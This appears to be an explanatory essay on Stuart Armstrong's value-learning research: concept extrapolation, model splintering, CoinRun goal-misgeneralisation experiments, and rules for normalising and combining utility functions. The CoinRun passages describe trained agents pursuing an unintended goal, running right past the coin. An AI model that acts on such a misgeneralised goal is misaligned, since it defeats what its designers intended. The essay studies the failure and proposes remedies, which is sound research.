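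Armstrong later proposed a more general form of this caution. If an AI system is trained to tell happy people from sad ones, everybody in the examples is human, so nothing in them stops the system from replacing people with cheerful robots. He therefore scores each world by log Q, where Q is how probable its features were in the training environment, and combines this with the original reward. For example, if we add a tenth of the base-10 logarithm to the reward, a world with a probability of one in ten loses 0.1, and one with a probability of one in a million loses 0.6.

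As he notes, this is almost certainly too restrictive, since it penalises anything new. Even the date eventually falls outside the range of the training data. He proposes listing the features that may change freely, such as time, and the pairs of features that may stop varying together. An AI doctor trained on healthy people could then learn to put brain activity ahead of digestion. But whoever writes that list has to decide in advance which changes matter.

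### Which physical systems have experiences

Consciousness is the hardest test of the procedure. The reader who had asked how a clustering algorithm could recognise consciousness suggested having an AI system do philosophy instead, since people seem to extend such concepts that way. We might be able to program or teach a system to do this if we better understood what we do when we philosophise.

In his reply, Armstrong left the question to symbol grounding, which for him means finding which real-world variables a symbol in someone's head predicts. This is reasonable for "alley", because anyone can check whether there is an alley, but it helps much less with experience. In people, experience goes along with having a brain, talking about one's feelings and flinching from injury. An octopus flinches but doesn't talk, and a computer program can talk without having a brain. More data about people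 won't show which of these features matters, because in people they nearly always occur together. Armstrong has therefore moved the difficulty to an earlier stage of the agenda without reducing it.

Armstrong later took a similar view of happiness. He argued that there is no answer yet to whether someone with no continuity of experience could be happy. People will have to choose which features count as happiness, although some choices are clearly bad, such as counting statues of happy people. That view is easier to accept for happiness than for consciousness. Many people believe that an octopus in a tank either suffers or doesn't, whatever anyone calls it. If they are right, an AI system could extend the concept coherently and still be wrong about whether the octopus suffers.

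### When a concept comes apart

By 2020 Armstrong saw these cases as examples of one problem, which he calls model splintering. It occurs when a person or an AI system moves to a better description of the world and finds that a goal stated in the old concepts no longer has a definite meaning. Concept extrapolation is the task of carrying an old concept across to the new description. One of Armstrong's examples, from a set of slides in *“Generalised” models*, is a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. His preferences were strong, but while Yugoslavia remained united he had little need to decide which of his loyalties came first.

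Some concepts have one clear successor and others have several. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong explained that inertial mass had only one real successor when physicists moved from Newton to relativity. Temperature has at least two, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold. Moral concepts can have one or several. He sees votes for women as a fairly direct extension of "all men are created equal", even though the people who wrote the phrase did not intend this.

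His formal version describes the world with a set of features, a set of environments where the description works, and a probability distribution over how the features go together. A new description refines an old one if it covers all the old environments, usually with finer distinctions, and is better by some standard such as accuracy. Take a new environment e\*, and let q(e\*) be the old environment we get by forgetting the new distinctions. A reward function R\* on the new description extends the old reward function R if

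R\*(e\*) = R(q(e\*))

whenever e\* corresponds to an old environment. Nothing constrains R\* anywhere else. If the old environments contain only things like carrots and sweets, every row of the table above satisfies the condition. R has splintered when several simple extensions satisfy it and disagree about the new environments.

The word "simple" is essential because "count the red objects, except for that one" is always a possible extension of "count the red objects". Without some way to exclude such extensions, every goal would splinter whenever a new object appeared. Armstrong leaves open how to measure simplicity and how much disagreement to tolerate, so splintering is a matter of degree. Measures of simplicity also depend on the language the rules are written in, which was already a weak point in the argument about inferring preferences from behaviour.

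An AI system should look for splintering by comparing its newest description with the original training environment, not just with the previous description. Suppose that in training every red object is a cube and every cube is red. If the system tracks only colour when it moves into the wider world, "count the red objects" carries over easily. When it later learns about shape, "red" still seems clear. But if it goes back to the training data, it finds that the goal might have been to count cubes. Because each step looks safe, comparing only with the previous description would miss this ambiguity, and the system would count red objects rather than cubes without anyone having chosen that.

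One commenter thought Armstrong was mixing up two problems. A classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs will fail on a white cat, even though the classifier's features haven't changed. The commenter would reserve the term "splintering" for cases where the system revises its own concepts. Preventing the first problem requires watching the environment, while preventing the second requires watching the system. Armstrong was more interested in what a system should do once a problem has occurred, and for that question the two look much alike. The commenter also warned against expecting any measure of uncertainty to detect every bad situation in advance.

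Armstrong's slides list several things the formalism doesn't yet handle well, including improving the probabilities and making the move between descriptions easy to understand. He told AXRP that the formalism might turn out to be useful only as a thinking tool.

### Choosing, asking or hedging

Once an AI system has noticed a splintering and listed the candidate extensions, it can carry on with one if that one is clearly the most natural. Otherwise it can ask a person, preferably by showing her a case on which the candidates disagree, or act cautiously until it knows more.

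Listing the possible rules already involves a judgement. In Armstrong's example for AXRP, each picture shows one handwritten digit above another. In training, both digits are 0 or both are 1, and people see two possible rules, one based on the top digit and one on the bottom. For a computer, every curve of every digit could be the basis of a rule. Further data without labels narrows the list. If the system sees many pictures with a 0 above a 1, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, other rules become relevant. So the system's environment largely determines which questions it can ask.

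Armstrong suggests that an AI system can act cautiously by combining the candidates with diminishing returns, for instance by adding their logarithms. Suppose one plan scores 9 on the first candidate and 1 on the second, and another scores 4 on both. A plain sum ranks the first plan higher, by 10 to 8. Adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the scores, so it ranks the second plan higher, by 16 to 9. This keeps the AI system from relying entirely on one reading of the concept. Like the smooth minimum, this method needs a natural zero.

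Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objected that two extensions may have nothing in common. Suppose he wants a high bank balance. One extension of that preference is always wanting a high balance. Another is wanting a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. Past that length, the two are opposites. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first gives a balance of x a score of x, and the second gives it 10 − x. Hedging by adding the scores gives 10 for every balance, and hedging by multiplying them favours a balance of 5, which is not the best balance under either extension.

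Armstrong answered that the log rule was a placeholder, and agreed that such methods fail when values are strictly opposed. He would ignore the second extension unless something in Filan's behaviour or preferences suggested a reversal. People treat similar puzzles in science this way, and the approach handles the blockchain case. But Filan also asked how a system could distinguish a longer blockchain from a change that matters enormously, such as everyone losing consciousness. Armstrong acknowledged that people use their own judgement to see the difference. The method needs the same judgement, which nobody has yet written down.

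### Experiments with pictures and games

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, has tried these ideas on small problems. In one, an image classifier learns from photographs in which every smiling face has the word HAPPY written across it and every unsmiling face has the word SAD. The labels therefore fit two rules, one about faces and one about text. The system then gets unlabelled photographs, including some where the face and the word conflict, and must produce a separate classifier for each rule. A mostly random method scores about 0.75. The company reports that its best method reached 0.925 when 10% of the unlabelled photographs contained a conflict. A commenter said the task looked a lot like sorting unlabelled pictures into four clusters. The test is conveniently structured, since its designers built in exactly two rules.

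In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an old story about a classifier that seemed to detect tanks but had only learned the weather. They trained an image classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and it relied on brightness. Their algorithm used unlabelled pictures to propose a second rule, then displayed the two pictures on which the rules disagreed most, so a person could see at once which rule detected tanks. Leask and colleagues gave no accuracy figures, and when a reader asked how the method worked, the reply pointed to a forthcoming paper.

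The most detailed results come from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first posted in 2021, agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right learned to run to the right. When the coin was elsewhere, they often went straight past it.

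Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in *CoinRun* on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. Their alternative, ACE, also explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward. It compared these levels with its training data and produced two candidate goals, which matched "reach the right-hand end" and "get the coin". One version of ACE hedged by maximising the average of the two. In the other, a person chose the goal after looking at two pictures, and the agent then trained on the new kind of level using its own estimate of that goal.

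| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, hedging between two goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The simplest agent got the coin in more than half the levels by bumping into it, so the standard agent, at 59%, was barely seeking coins. Armstrong and colleagues report a more than fourfold improvement, based on each agent's gain over the simplest one (16.20 points for ACE and 3.63 for the standard agent). ACE's direct lead over the standard agent is 12.57 points. Unlike the standard agent, ACE also practised in the new levels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of finding the right goal. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes it hard for others to check. Still, even without human help, the hedging agent did better than the standard one, and one well-chosen question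 added another six points.

Varied training offers a simpler remedy. The 2021 study found that the failure became rarer as the researchers placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins across the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find a coin anywhere. This suggests that, for partial preferences, mildly unusual questions might separate two concepts without questions about conscious plants. But the researchers knew that the coin could be somewhere other than the right-hand wall. With "natural" or "happiness", somebody has to think of a case where the concept differs from what usually accompanies it before they can ask about it.

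All these systems learned from labels or a game's reward, and the designers knew the correct answer to each test. A similar ambiguity arises in a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons to score an AI system's outputs, whenever two qualities always occur together in those comparisons. We can't infer from the coin results how often a reward model would score outputs by the wrong quality, and for many human values no designer knows the correct answer.

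For this last reason, Armstrong doubts that AI systems will learn to generalise values simply by becoming more capable. When a system's concepts describe the facts badly, feedback from the world corrects it, and it can drop a concept that has stopped being useful. Nothing comparable corrects how it extends "human" within a value, and it must not simply drop that concept. Some readers expect steady progress on one skill after another to be good enough, and Armstrong concedes that both sides can read the evidence as confirming their view. His own solution is still a plan. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) writes that a small research team, once funded, would produce, among other things, solutions to the parts of the problem, which are noticing that a situation is new in a way that matters for values, working out which concepts bear on it, and extending the values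 with less and less human help.

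## Setting a common unit from each preference's range, average or variance

Even when a partial preference covers every world, its utility function has an arbitrary unit. One way to fix the unit is to divide the function by the spread of its values over some set of options. Armstrong studied such rules with Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true and weights each theory by her credence, meaning how probable she thinks it is. The arithmetic is the same for one person's partial preferences, with weights in place of credences.

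Combining moral theories without a common unit can give too much weight to the theory with the larger numbers. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong imagines someone who gives 99% credence to average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average utility, and 1% to total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum. In an otherwise empty universe, she can create one person with a utility of 2 or a thousand people with a utility of 1 each. Adding the raw numbers, weighted by credence, gives 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 2 = 2 for the one person and 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99 for the thousand. Total utilitarianism determines the choice because its numbers grow with the population, even though she thinks it is almost certainly false.

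### Five measures of spread

Let q(o) be the share that we give to option o, with equal shares if we have no better idea. The average of U is then μ = Σ q(o)U(o). The five rules measure the size of U like this:

- Min–max, which economists call the zero–one rule: max U − min U
- Mean–max: max U − μ
- Min–mean: μ − min U
- Variance: σ = √( Σ q(o)(U(o) − μ)² )
- Mean difference: Σ Σ q(o)q(o′)|U(o) − U(o′)|, summed over all pairs of options

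Each rule divides U by its own measure of U's size. To set the variance to 1, we divide by the standard deviation σ. Dividing by σ² would overcorrect, because doubling U quadruples σ², so the doubled function would end up with half the influence of the original. A constant function has size zero under all five rules, and we can leave it unscaled because it never affects a choice.

Min–max gives every preference the same distance between its best and worst options. Armstrong didn't see why the worst option should matter, and he suspected that including it invites extortion. Mean–max leaves it out and equalises the distance between each preference's average and its best option. The average is the expected value of a randomly chosen option, so this distance is the gain from choosing the best option instead of choosing at random. It is also the most an agent ignorant of her own utility function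 would give up to discover it. Armstrong liked this rule best. Min–mean equalises the distance between the average and the worst option, and he saw no point in it. Variance equalises the typical distance from the average, with large distances counting extra because the formula squares them. Mean difference equalises the average gap between two options drawn at random.

Two of these rules were first suggested to argue that the choice of rule is arbitrary. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed min–max for moral theories, and Andrew Sepielli asked why anyone should equalise the maximum and minimum rather than the maximum and the mean. Decades earlier, the economist Amartya Sen had made a similar complaint about using min–max between people, with an alternative that amounts to min–mean.

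### Smiles, and too many smiles

Armstrong's test case has a hundred people and 101 worlds, one for each number n of people smiling. Someone thinks more smiles are better, which gives U₁ = 2n − 100, but also finds it creepy when almost everyone smiles, which gives U₂ = 2·min(94 − n, 0). U₂ is 0 up to 94 smiles, then falls by 2 with each further smile, reaching −12 when all hundred people smile. Its values across the 101 worlds add up to −42, so its average is −42/101, or −0.416, and its mean–max size is 0.416.

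| Rule | Size of U₁ | Size of U₂ | Size of −U₂ | Best n | Best n with both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max | 200 | 12 | 12 | 94 | 0 and 100 tie |
| Mean–max | 100 | 0.416 | 11.6 | 94 | 0 |
| Min–mean | 100 | 11.6 | 0.416 | 94 | 100 |
| Variance (σ) | 58.3 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 94 | 100 |
| Mean difference | 67.3 | 0.796 | 0.796 | 94 | 100 |

With equal weights, all five rules rank 94 smiles highest. Up to 94, only U₁ changes, so more smiles are better. Beyond 94, each smile adds 2 divided by the size of U₁ and subtracts 2 divided by the size of U₂. The size of U₂ is smaller under every rule, so each smile subtracts more than it adds and the total falls.

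The weight that U₂, the sense of creepiness, needs in order to change which world is best depends on the normalisation rule. If U₁ has a weight of 1, U₂ needs a weight above 0.06 under min–max, 0.032 under variance and only 0.0042 under mean–max. Below each rule's threshold, the best world is the one in which everybody smiles.

Reversing both preferences puts them in conflict. The person now dislikes smiles, except that once 94 people are smiling she also has a reason to want more. The best world has either no smiles or a hundred. Going from none to a hundred lowers −U₁ by its whole range and raises −U₂ by its whole range, so which world is better depends on how many units each range contains. Under min–max each contains one, and the two worlds tie. Under variance, −U₁ loses 200/58.3 = 3.43 units and −U₂ gains 12/1.85 = 6.48, so everybody should smile. Under mean–max, −U₁ loses 2 units and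 −U₂ gains 12/11.6 = 1.04, so nobody should. Her preferences and their weights are the same in all three cases, so the different results come only from the choice of rule.

### Four tests

Armstrong tested the rules against four axioms.

Reflection requires U and −U to have the same size. Mean–max fails this badly, giving U₂ a size of 0.416 and −U₂ a size of 11.6. Min–mean also fails, with the two sizes swapped.

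Indifference to cloned options requires that listing an option twice change nothing. Suppose someone describes the creepy worlds in more detail than the rest and so lists each of worlds 95 to 100 twice. There are now 107 worlds, and the average of U₂ is −84/107. Its mean–max size nearly doubles, to 0.785, while its range stays at 12. This duplication can change the decision. If creepiness has a weight of 0.006 against 1 for smiles, mean–max ranks 94 smiles first before the duplication and 100 smiles first after it.

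The two irrelevance axioms apply the same idea to information. Armstrong's options are policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. He scores each policy by its expected utility. If an observation makes no difference to any of the utility functions, removing it should not change how they combine.

Weak irrelevance covers the case in which the only possible observations are irrelevant. Suppose someone will choose one of three films after seeing a traffic light that is equally likely to be red or green. One preference scores the films 1, 0 and 0, and another scores them 1, ½ and 0. If we ignore the light, both have a mean difference of 4/9. If we instead calculate the mean difference over policies, such as "the first film on red, the third on green", we get 28/81 and 26/81. These are no longer equal, so the mean-difference rule fails. Variance passes, because the light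 halves both variances and so doesn't change their ratio.

Strong irrelevance adds a further possible observation, which can change a preference's standard deviation. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to have to lay out a garden, which affects only preference U, or choose a concert, which affects only preference V. Each decision has a good option worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. Across the possible policies, the expected utility for each preference has a range of ½ and a standard deviation of ¼. Now suppose that, in the concert case only, the system also sees whether a distant star looks slightly redder or bluer than expected. A policy can now make a different choice for each colour, and those that choose well for one colour and badly for the other give V a value in the middle of its range. V's standard deviation falls to 0.177, so dividing by it gives V 41% more influence. With 100 equally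 likely shades, V's influence would be ten times what it was without the observation. The range stays at ½ and the distance from average to best stays at ¼.

| Axiom | Min–max | Mean–max | Min–mean | Variance | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cloned options | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Weak irrelevance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong irrelevance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

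Armstrong was surprised that min–max, which he called the dumbest of the rules, came out best. It worried him greatly that variance and mean difference failed the last test, because this means that we cannot separate out the irrelevant variables in the universe and ignore them. Under these rules, for example, the colour of the ink in a proposal could shift the balance between two moral theories.

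Min–max passes all four tests, but its result still depends on which options are on the list. Suppose a comedy scores 1 and a thriller 0 on a wish for a calm evening, while they score 0 and 1 on a wish for a clever plot, which has a weight of 0.9. The comedy wins by 1 to 0.9. Now add a house fire to the list, scored −9 for calm and 0 for plot. The range of the first preference becomes 10, the comedy's advantage shrinks to 0.1, and the thriller wins, even though nobody was considering the fire. Armstrong notes that no method avoids this kind of dependence while also respecting unanimous preferences and preventing one utility function from determining every choice.

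A commenter objected that min–max lets extremely remote possibilities determine behaviour, and that it gives overwhelming weight to theories on which nothing very bad can happen. Armstrong replied that the best and worst values are expected utilities of policies, not the most extreme things that might occur, which made the rule "a bit less stupid". This helps if no policy makes a house fire likely, but it helps much less with extended partial preferences, where the best and worst values are taken over every possible world.

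### The case for variance as an equal say

Armstrong's collaborators Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reached a firmer conclusion than he did. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), they argue that variance normalisation is the best rule of this kind. They judge rules by a principle of equal say, under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) has a chapter on variance normalisation, which it calls "variance voting".

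They reject mean–max and min–mean because both treat a theory and its mirror image differently. They argue that a theory on which nearly every option is fine and a few are terrible should have the same influence as one on which nearly every option is poor and a few are wonderful. They know of no argument for treating unlikely but extremely good outcomes differently from unlikely but extremely bad ones.

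Armstrong considers 101 worlds, with one preference that singles out a single world as best and another that singles out a single world as worst. Mean–max normalisation puts a gap of 1.01 between the best world and the rest for the first preference, and a gap of 101 between the worst world and the rest for the second. He thinks this difference is acceptable, even desirable, because satisfying the second preference rules out only one world and leaves a hundred in which other preferences could be satisfied, while satisfying the first rules out all but one. On this view, a preference's influence depends on how much satisfying it restricts the others, and someone who accepts this has a reason to give up reflection.

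The argument against min–max uses a case in which a lie would save Sophie's family from a murderer at the door. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying, and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Min–max makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as going from the top of that range to the bottom is on the utilitarian one. Saving a family of four is worth only about 4 twenty-billionths of that range, so under min–max she must tell the truth, and this would hold even if her credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%.

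Normalising by variance doesn't guarantee that Sophie should lie. Suppose the absolutist theory forbids half of all options. Its standard deviation is then half the gap between forbidden and permitted, so lying is 2 units worse than telling the truth. Saving four lives is worth 4/σ units, where σ is the standard deviation, in lives, of the utilitarian values. She should lie only if 0.99 × 4/σ is greater than 0.01 × 2, which requires σ to be below 198. σ may well be that small if the options are the kind an ordinary person faces, but it won't be if they include founding and destroying civilisations, and Sophie then tells the murderer the truth again.

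Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two formal arguments. One starts from a flat theory, which values all options equally and so has no influence. They measure a theory's say by its distance from the nearest flat one, treating its values as coordinates. With ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest flat theory sits at the average, and the distance is

√( Σ (U(o) − μ)² ),

which is proportional to the standard deviation for a given number of options. Equal distances therefore mean equal variances. But other distances give other rules. Using the largest single difference as the distance gives half the range, and so leads to min–max. Adding up the absolute differences leads to a further rule based on the average distance from the median. The film scores 1, 0, 0 and 1, ½, 0 are equally far from flat by both of these measures, at ½ and 1, but their straight-line distances are 0.82 and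 0.71. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, and they concede that it isn't obviously correct.

Their other argument comes from the theory of voting power. Adding a tiny amount p of credence in theory T shifts the comparison between options A and B by about p(T(A) − T(B)). This changes the decision only if B was ahead by less than that amount. If we know nothing about how the rest of the credence will lie, the chance of so close a contest is proportional to the shift. Averaged over all pairs of options, T's chance of changing the decision is therefore proportional to the mean difference between the values it assigns to two options. So if an equal say means an equal chance of changing the decision, only the mean-difference rule gives every theory an equal say.

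But a decisive vote matters more when more is at stake. When T changes the decision from B to A, the gain by T's own standard is T(A) − T(B), so the expected gain is proportional to (T(A) − T(B))². The average of that square over all pairs is twice the variance of T. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that variance normalisation is the only rule that equalises this expected gain. The proof assumes that the uncertainty is smooth, that no option is favoured in advance, and that the presence of one option in a decision is independent of which others are present.

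The result depends partly on the rule being tested, because the proof measures each theory's gain in the normalised units that the rule sets. When each rule is judged in its own units, variance normalisation equalises gains and the other rules do not. Someone who thinks one theory's units represent much larger stakes will not accept that the gains are equal.

### Choosing which options to count

Every rule except min–max needs a measure of how much each option counts, and even min–max needs a list of the options. Lockhart's proposal was narrow, meaning that it reset the unit for each decision according to the options available. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every narrow rule can lead a person to make cyclical choices. Their example uses three theories, with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

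| Option | R (0.4) | S (0.3) | T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If we reset the unit for each pair of options, every theory has the same size of gap between the two, so the option with more credence behind it wins. B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4, which forms a cycle. If we instead set the unit once over all three options, where the theories already have the same range and variance, the totals are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C. This ranks C first, B second and A third, with no cycle.

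A broad rule sets one unit for every decision a person might face. It also allows a decision to matter more to one theory than to another, as a small lie matters more to a follower of Kant than to a utilitarian. But applying the rule requires knowing roughly where an option lies among all possible options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this requirement because they are describing what makes a decision correct, and they postpone the question of how to reach one. Armstrong can't postpone it, because he wants a utility function that an AI system could use.

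They propose using a person's fundamental prior as the measure, meaning the probabilities she would start from before any evidence. If the measure were her current credences, the unit would change as she learned more, and she could knowingly choose an option she would soon regret. Using a fixed prior is difficult when comparing different people, because their priors differ. That problem doesn't arise when combining one person's partial preferences, but someone still has to find out what her prior is.

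A measure over worlds solves the problem of exact copies. If the two copies of each creepy world split the original's probability, all the sizes return to their old values, and Armstrong agrees that dropping the cloning axiom becomes more reasonable with such a measure. Unbounded functions remain a problem even with a measure. If adding happy people always makes a world better, there is no best world, so neither min–max nor mean–max gives a size, and the variance may also be infinite.

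One commenter pointed out that nobody can list all the policies open to an agent, so a usable rule should work on a random sample, and thought that variance would do best there. That is plausible for U₁. For U₂, a random sample of 20 worlds has only an 18% chance of including the world where everybody smiles, which min–max needs. But the sample also has a 29% chance of missing all six creepy worlds, in which case the estimated variance is zero and variance normalisation fails too.

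### Objections to equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise the objection to their own principle of equal say that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. If nearly every decision is trivial according to a theory, perhaps we should represent it that way. Their answer depends on what normalisation is for. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say is relevant to describing how the stakes of two theories really compare. But they think it is a promising guide if the aim is to keep an improbable theory with enormous stakes from deciding everything, or to find a workable compromise when there is no fact about how the stakes compare.

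A wish for company at the cinema has even less claim to fair treatment than a moral theory does. But Armstrong's scheme uses equal say only to define a weight of 1, and the weights then make the preferences unequal again. The scheme works if the rule's definition of "equally strong" matches what the person means by it. In the smiles example with equal weights, one step into the creepy region cancels about 17 ordinary smiles under min–max, 31 under variance and 240 under mean–max, although there are only a hundred people. If we asked the person how many smiles such a step was worth, she could probably give a rough answer. That answer would set the unit directly, without statistics about worlds she had never pictured, which is the idea behind units based on trade-offs.

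In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that following one's most probable moral theory can lead to a sequence of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite choices, according to every theory in which one has any credence. He finds that variance normalisation has the same problem, as do other methods that do without real comparisons between theories.

Such a case is easy to construct for narrow rules. Suppose a person gives three theories equal credence and faces three yes-or-no decisions. Each yes gains 1 on two of the theories and loses 10 on the third, and the losing theory is different each time. A narrow rule shrinks the loss of 10 to the same size as the gains of 1, so the two gains outweigh the loss and she says yes three times. On every theory, she has then gained 2 and lost 10. This cannot happen when units and weights are fixed in advance,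 because a sequence that is better on every theory also has a higher total. Armstrong's single utility function therefore avoids this problem, provided that nobody recalculates the units along the way.

### The economists' case for the zero–one rule

Economists have mostly defended min–max, starting from a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that several people, and a planner acting for them, all have preferences over gambles that obey expected utility theory, and that the planner respects unanimous preferences. Harsanyi showed that the planner must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the people's utilities, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Relative utilitarianism sets the weights by scaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and counting everyone's equally.

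*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives this rule from weakened versions of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. One of Arrow's conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, makes society's choice between two options depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens argue that evidence about strength of preference has to come from comparisons with further options. They therefore drop the condition's requirement that society ignore strength of preference, and relative utilitarianism is then the only rule that satisfies the remaining conditions.

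A simpler derivation, by Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, shows why the answer is the range and not some other measure of spread. They look at how the planner trades people off. If one person's chance of getting her favourite outcome instead of her least favourite rises by 1%, how far must another person's chance fall to leave the planner indifferent? They add three conditions to Harsanyi's:

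- Separability: the trade-off between two people depends only on those two people's preferences.
- Invariance: if everyone regards an outcome as equivalent to some gamble over the other outcomes, then a change in which gamble that is does not affect the trade-off.
- Anonymity: the planner treats everyone alike.

Together these conditions force the answer to be 1% in every case, which is relative utilitarianism. Of these, invariance rules out normalising by variance. Suppose someone's best outcome is worth 1 and her worst 0, and a third outcome is a raffle ticket for the best. Raising the ticket's chance of winning from 50% to 90% leaves the range at 1 but raises the standard deviation of the three values from 0.41 to 0.45, so a planner using variance would give her less influence. The invariance condition resembles Armstrong's cloning axiom, since both require that adding or altering redundant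 options should not change anyone's influence.

In their proofs, Börgers and Choo assume at least three people, more than six times as many outcomes as people, and a specially restricted set of preferences. They describe what a planner's choices would reveal and don't claim that anyone ought to compare people this way. Dhillon (1995) used similar conditions in an earlier derivation, in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, but Börgers and Choo found errors in the version published in 1998 and don't know whether the derivation can be repaired.

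Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, need only one condition beyond Harsanyi's framework. If two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between two gambles, and everyone else is indifferent, then society should be indifferent too. But they measure strength of preference on each person's 0-to-1 scale, so the condition already assumes min–max normalisation. They acknowledge that this is a moral assumption, which treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if they don't.

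That assumption has some appeal between people because it expresses a kind of equality. It has much less appeal between one person's partial preferences, where nobody supposes that a wish for company at the cinema can matter as much as a horror of torture. Armstrong's weights violate anonymity, which leaves only the invariance condition from the economists' case. That condition still gives min–max an advantage whenever the list of worlds depends partly on how somebody happened to describe them.

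### Exaggerated reports

Armstrong notes that any of these rules can reward people for misreporting their own preferences. The size of the gain and the most effective kind of lie depend on the rule. Suppose someone values three options at 1, 0.4 and 0 and doesn't know which two will be in close contention. The reasoning about voting power implies that a report's expected benefit is proportional to the reported gap times the true gap, summed over the three pairs of options and divided by the size of the reported function. The table compares an honest report with two lies, one that only the best option is any good (1, 0, 0) and the other that only the worst is bad (1, 1, 0). The numbers are comparable only within a row.

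| Rule | Honest (1, 0.4, 0) | Only the best is good | Only the worst is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max | 1.52 | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| Mean–max | 2.85 | 2.40 | 4.20 |
| Min–mean | 3.26 | 4.80 | 2.10 |
| Variance | 3.70 | 3.39 | 2.97 |
| Mean difference | 3.42 | 3.60 | 3.15 |

Honest reporting is the best strategy only when variance sets the unit. Moving the middle option's score to an extreme increases the spread of the reported scores, and dividing by that larger spread more than cancels the gain from exaggerating. This holds for any number of options as long as every pair is equally likely to be close.

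Honest reporting loses its advantage when she knows which options could win. If only the options worth 1 and 0.4 have a chance, an honest report gives her a normalised gap of 1.46 between them, while reporting that only the best option is good gives her 2.12. More generally, variance normalisation protects against false reports when all participants share the same beliefs about which outcomes are likely.

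Under min–max, a voter who wants to exploit the rule picks a threshold, then gives 1 to every option above it and 0 to every option below it. If everyone does this, the method becomes approval voting, in which people mark the options they find acceptable.

Armstrong hopes to read partial preferences from people's mental models instead of asking people to report them, which would make it harder to lie about them. But a person who knows the rule could still try to change what she wants. Abram Demski, who has written about ways of comparing utilities, observes that min–max would reward people for sincerely adopting extreme preferences, and he suggests that political outrage and black-and-white thinking may be a real-life parallel.

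Demski also reports that Jameson Quinn, a voting theorist, warned him rather strongly against variance normalisation. Quinn argued that voters' beliefs about the likely outcomes of an election differ widely, and that the strategic voting this kind of rule encourages is particularly bad when they do. A voting method should also be judged ultimately by how good its outcomes are, not by how well it resists strategy. Demski didn't follow all of the justification, but he came away thinking that min–max was probably better in practice, because it reduces to approval voting, which is a fairly good method. Quinn recommended 3-2-1 voting, but Demski doubted that it provides any theory of how to combine utility functions.

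## Setting a common unit from trade-offs and reference points

We can also set the common unit by asking the person how two of her preferences compare, which none of the five statistical rules takes into account. In the smiles example, we can ask how many ordinary smiles she would give up to avoid one step of creepiness, meaning one more smile beyond the 94th. One smile and one step of creepiness each change their own function by 2, so if she answers five, we multiply the creepiness function by 5 and add it to the other function.

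Her answer sets both the unit and the weight. When she says "five smiles", she has already taken into account how much she cares about each thing, so applying a separate weight afterwards would count that twice. All the statistical rules give a higher figure than hers when the weights are equal.

If a person is indifferent between a gain of ΔU on preference U and a gain of ΔV on preference V, the total is U + kV, with k = ΔU/ΔV. Ten preferences need only nine such comparisons, as long as the comparisons link all ten. Any further comparisons test whether the person's answers are consistent. For example, if A is worth two of B, and B is worth three of C, then A should be worth six of C.

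### Copying the person's own exchange rates

In his post *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, Armstrong argues that designers should copy how people actually trade off their preferences, rather than choose a formula in advance, such as a weighted sum or a smooth minimum. The agenda also bases the final decision on the person's own exchange rate, which would let an AI system treat preferences about identity and preferences about the world in the same way.

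Exchange rates change with circumstances. Suppose someone's total is log c + log s, where c is her weekly hours of company and s her weekly hours of solitude. With 2 hours of company and 12 of solitude, an extra minute of company is worth six minutes of solitude to her. With the amounts reversed, it is worth a sixth of a minute. If we score both preferences in equal steps, no fixed multiplier can reproduce both rates. We can therefore use trade-offs to correct the even spacing that the extension rules produce by default.

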